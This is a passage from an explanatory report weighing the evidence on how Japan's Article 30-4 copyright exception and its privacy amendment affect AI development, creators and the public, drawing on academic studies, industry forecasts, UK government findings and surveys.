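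A simple comparison like this could mislead, because countries with generous exceptions might also have richer universities. The study therefore also looked at the rule of law. If copyright holds researchers back, a restrictive law should do so most where people generally obey the law. Handke and colleagues did find that stronger rule of law went with less data mining research in the countries that required consent. Wealth is a poor explanation for this, since wealthy countries tend to have both strong legal systems and well-funded research. Copyright Evidence's summary of the study, *Handke et al. (2021)*, presents the combination of strict copyright and strong rule of law as one of the main results.

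The study is good evidence that permission rules can discourage some research, but it doesn't show that a copyright exception produces successful AI companies. A university group may abandon a project because it lacks the resources to contact 200 publishers, while a company with billions of dollars can buy licences or train its models in another country. The study also appeared before generative AI became widespread.

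*Copyright and the Dynamics of Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper presented at a 2025 conference, addresses the question about industry more directly. It compared countries by how broad their copyright exceptions were. Those with broader exceptions had more AI publications, patent filings and new ventures, and were more active in open-source projects. But the exceptions may not be the cause. The United States has fair use, for example, but that does not necessarily explain Silicon Valley's success. A strong technology industry may also lead to broader exceptions, because more companies lobby for them, as Japan's electronics industry did before the 2018 reform.

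Industry has paid for more precise forecasts, mostly about Britain. CCIA, an American technology trade association, commissioned *Estimating the impact of a TDM exception* (2025), which estimated how much an exception for commercial text and data mining would add to investment over twelve months. The estimate relied on a survey of AI developers and investors, who had an obvious reason to say that an exception would make them invest more. Public First, in research for Microsoft, modelled how four policies would affect AI adoption and economic growth by 2035. Results like these depend on how much the modeller assumes copyright holds AI back.

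Copyright owners have challenged that assumption. Copyright Agency's *New UK report finds tech companies' economic modelling defective* (2026) describes a review that criticised three such reports for treating copyright as the main constraint when skills, computing capacity and energy might matter more, and for ignoring losses to the creative industries. Copyright Agency represents copyright owners, so it is no more neutral than the trade association. The point about other constraints is still a good one, and Japan's investment figures are consistent with it.

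The UK government reviewed the available evidence and declined to put a money value on any of its four options. It judged that a broad copyright exception without an opt-out, the option closest to Japan's law, would be best for growth in the AI sector. But it called the effect uncertain and dependent on other barriers, and warned that such an exception could reduce investment in creative work. The government had preferred a compromise, an exception with an opt-out, as in the EU, but most people who responded to its consultation rejected it, according to its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. Creative businesses thought an opt-out would be impractical, and some AI companies thought it would leave Britain less competitive than other countries.

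None of these studies isolates the effect of Article 30-4. Most statements by politicians and business leaders about the article and the later laws are predictions. The investment figures do not confirm Keidanren's 2018 prediction that the copyright reform would strongly support innovation, and it is too early to judge Matsumoto's warning about an "AI colony".

### Why the effect of Japan's law is hard to isolate

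The 2018 reform changed little except for businesses that shared or sold datasets, so comparing Japanese AI before and after January 2019 would be a poor test of its effects. A useful study might follow those businesses and compare them with similar firms in a country that kept its old rules. National investment totals are much too broad to show a change of this kind.

Comparing Japan with other countries runs into different problems:

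- **Computing power.** Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Permission to copy the web is of little use to a developer that cannot afford to train on it.
- **Capital and talent.** American start-ups can raise very large sums and hire from established AI companies. A Japanese start-up with the same legal rights has fewer investors to approach and fewer experienced researchers to recruit.
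- **Language.** Far more text exists in English than in Japanese. An exception lets developers copy what exists, but it cannot create more.
- **Foreign competitors.** Google can use Article 30-4 in Japan on the same terms as SB Intuitions. If a foreign company uses the exception to build a better Japanese chatbot, Japanese customers gain while Japanese developers face stronger competition.

AI developers currently seem to spend little on data. The UK government estimates that the worldwide market for AI training datasets was worth £2.2 billion in 2024, about 1% of global investment in AI. This estimate excludes the large amount of data that developers have taken from the web for free. If every country required licences for that data, the share would rise, perhaps by a lot. The low figure therefore doesn't show that copyright exceptions are worthless to developers.

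Access to data may matter more in future. Some leading researchers say that developers have used up high-quality public text, while Stanford HAI cites projections that it could run out between 2026 and 2032 and reports that synthetic data still cannot fully replace real data in the first stage of training. If these claims are right, hospital records and other unpublished data may become more valuable, and Japan's privacy amendment could help its developers more than the copyright exception has. Specialised products, such as software that reads scans, would probably benefit first, because a few million patient records will not make up for a shortage of computing power in building a general chatbot.

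### What creators and the public may have lost

Evidence that the laws have caused harm is also weak. In 2023 Arts Workers Japan, an association for people in the arts, surveyed nearly 27,000 of them online. About 94% were worried that AI would infringe rights or cause similar harm, and more than half feared losing work. But people who were already worried were probably more likely to answer, and their fear of losing work doesn't show that they lost income.

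Creators would struggle to give better answers about training, because most do not know whether anyone has used their work to train AI. In a British survey of artists that the UK government cites, 22% had identified their work in AI training and 63% were unsure.

Even a reliable figure for lost income would not show how much of the loss Article 30-4 caused. Suppose an illustrator in Osaka loses half her commissions to an image generator. If an American company trained it in America, she would have lost them under any Japanese copyright law. Uncertainty about where training happens therefore weakens both the claim that the exception has made Japan competitive and the claim that it has ruined Japanese creators. *Copyright and the Dynamics of Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* raises the longer-term danger that broad exceptions will discourage people from making new works, an effect that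 would take many years to measure. The paper discusses mandatory licensing as a way to keep data available while paying the people who produce it.

The public is uneasy about privacy but uses AI anyway. In February 2026 the Cabinet Office's Consumer Commission surveyed 1,442 generative AI users aged ten or over, as reported in 客観日本's *10代中心 55％に利用者急増 内閣府消費者委員会生成AI調査* (2026). About 60% were worried about violations of privacy or misuse of personal information. More than half nevertheless trusted generative AI, and 57% said it had made their lives better, while 1.5% said it had made them worse. The communications ministry similarly found that concern had grown about every risk it had also asked about a year earlier, even as the number of users doubled.

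These surveys cover AI services that people choose to use. A person who asks a chatbot for recipes may still object to a clinic giving her psychiatric history to a developer. A critic of the privacy amendment feared that patients would lose trust in doctors, but this effect cannot appear until hospitals start to use the exception. Researchers could ask patients now what they withhold from their doctors, and ask again after the exception takes effect. They will also be able to count the notices that companies must publish, which will make the privacy exception easier to evaluate than Article 30-4.
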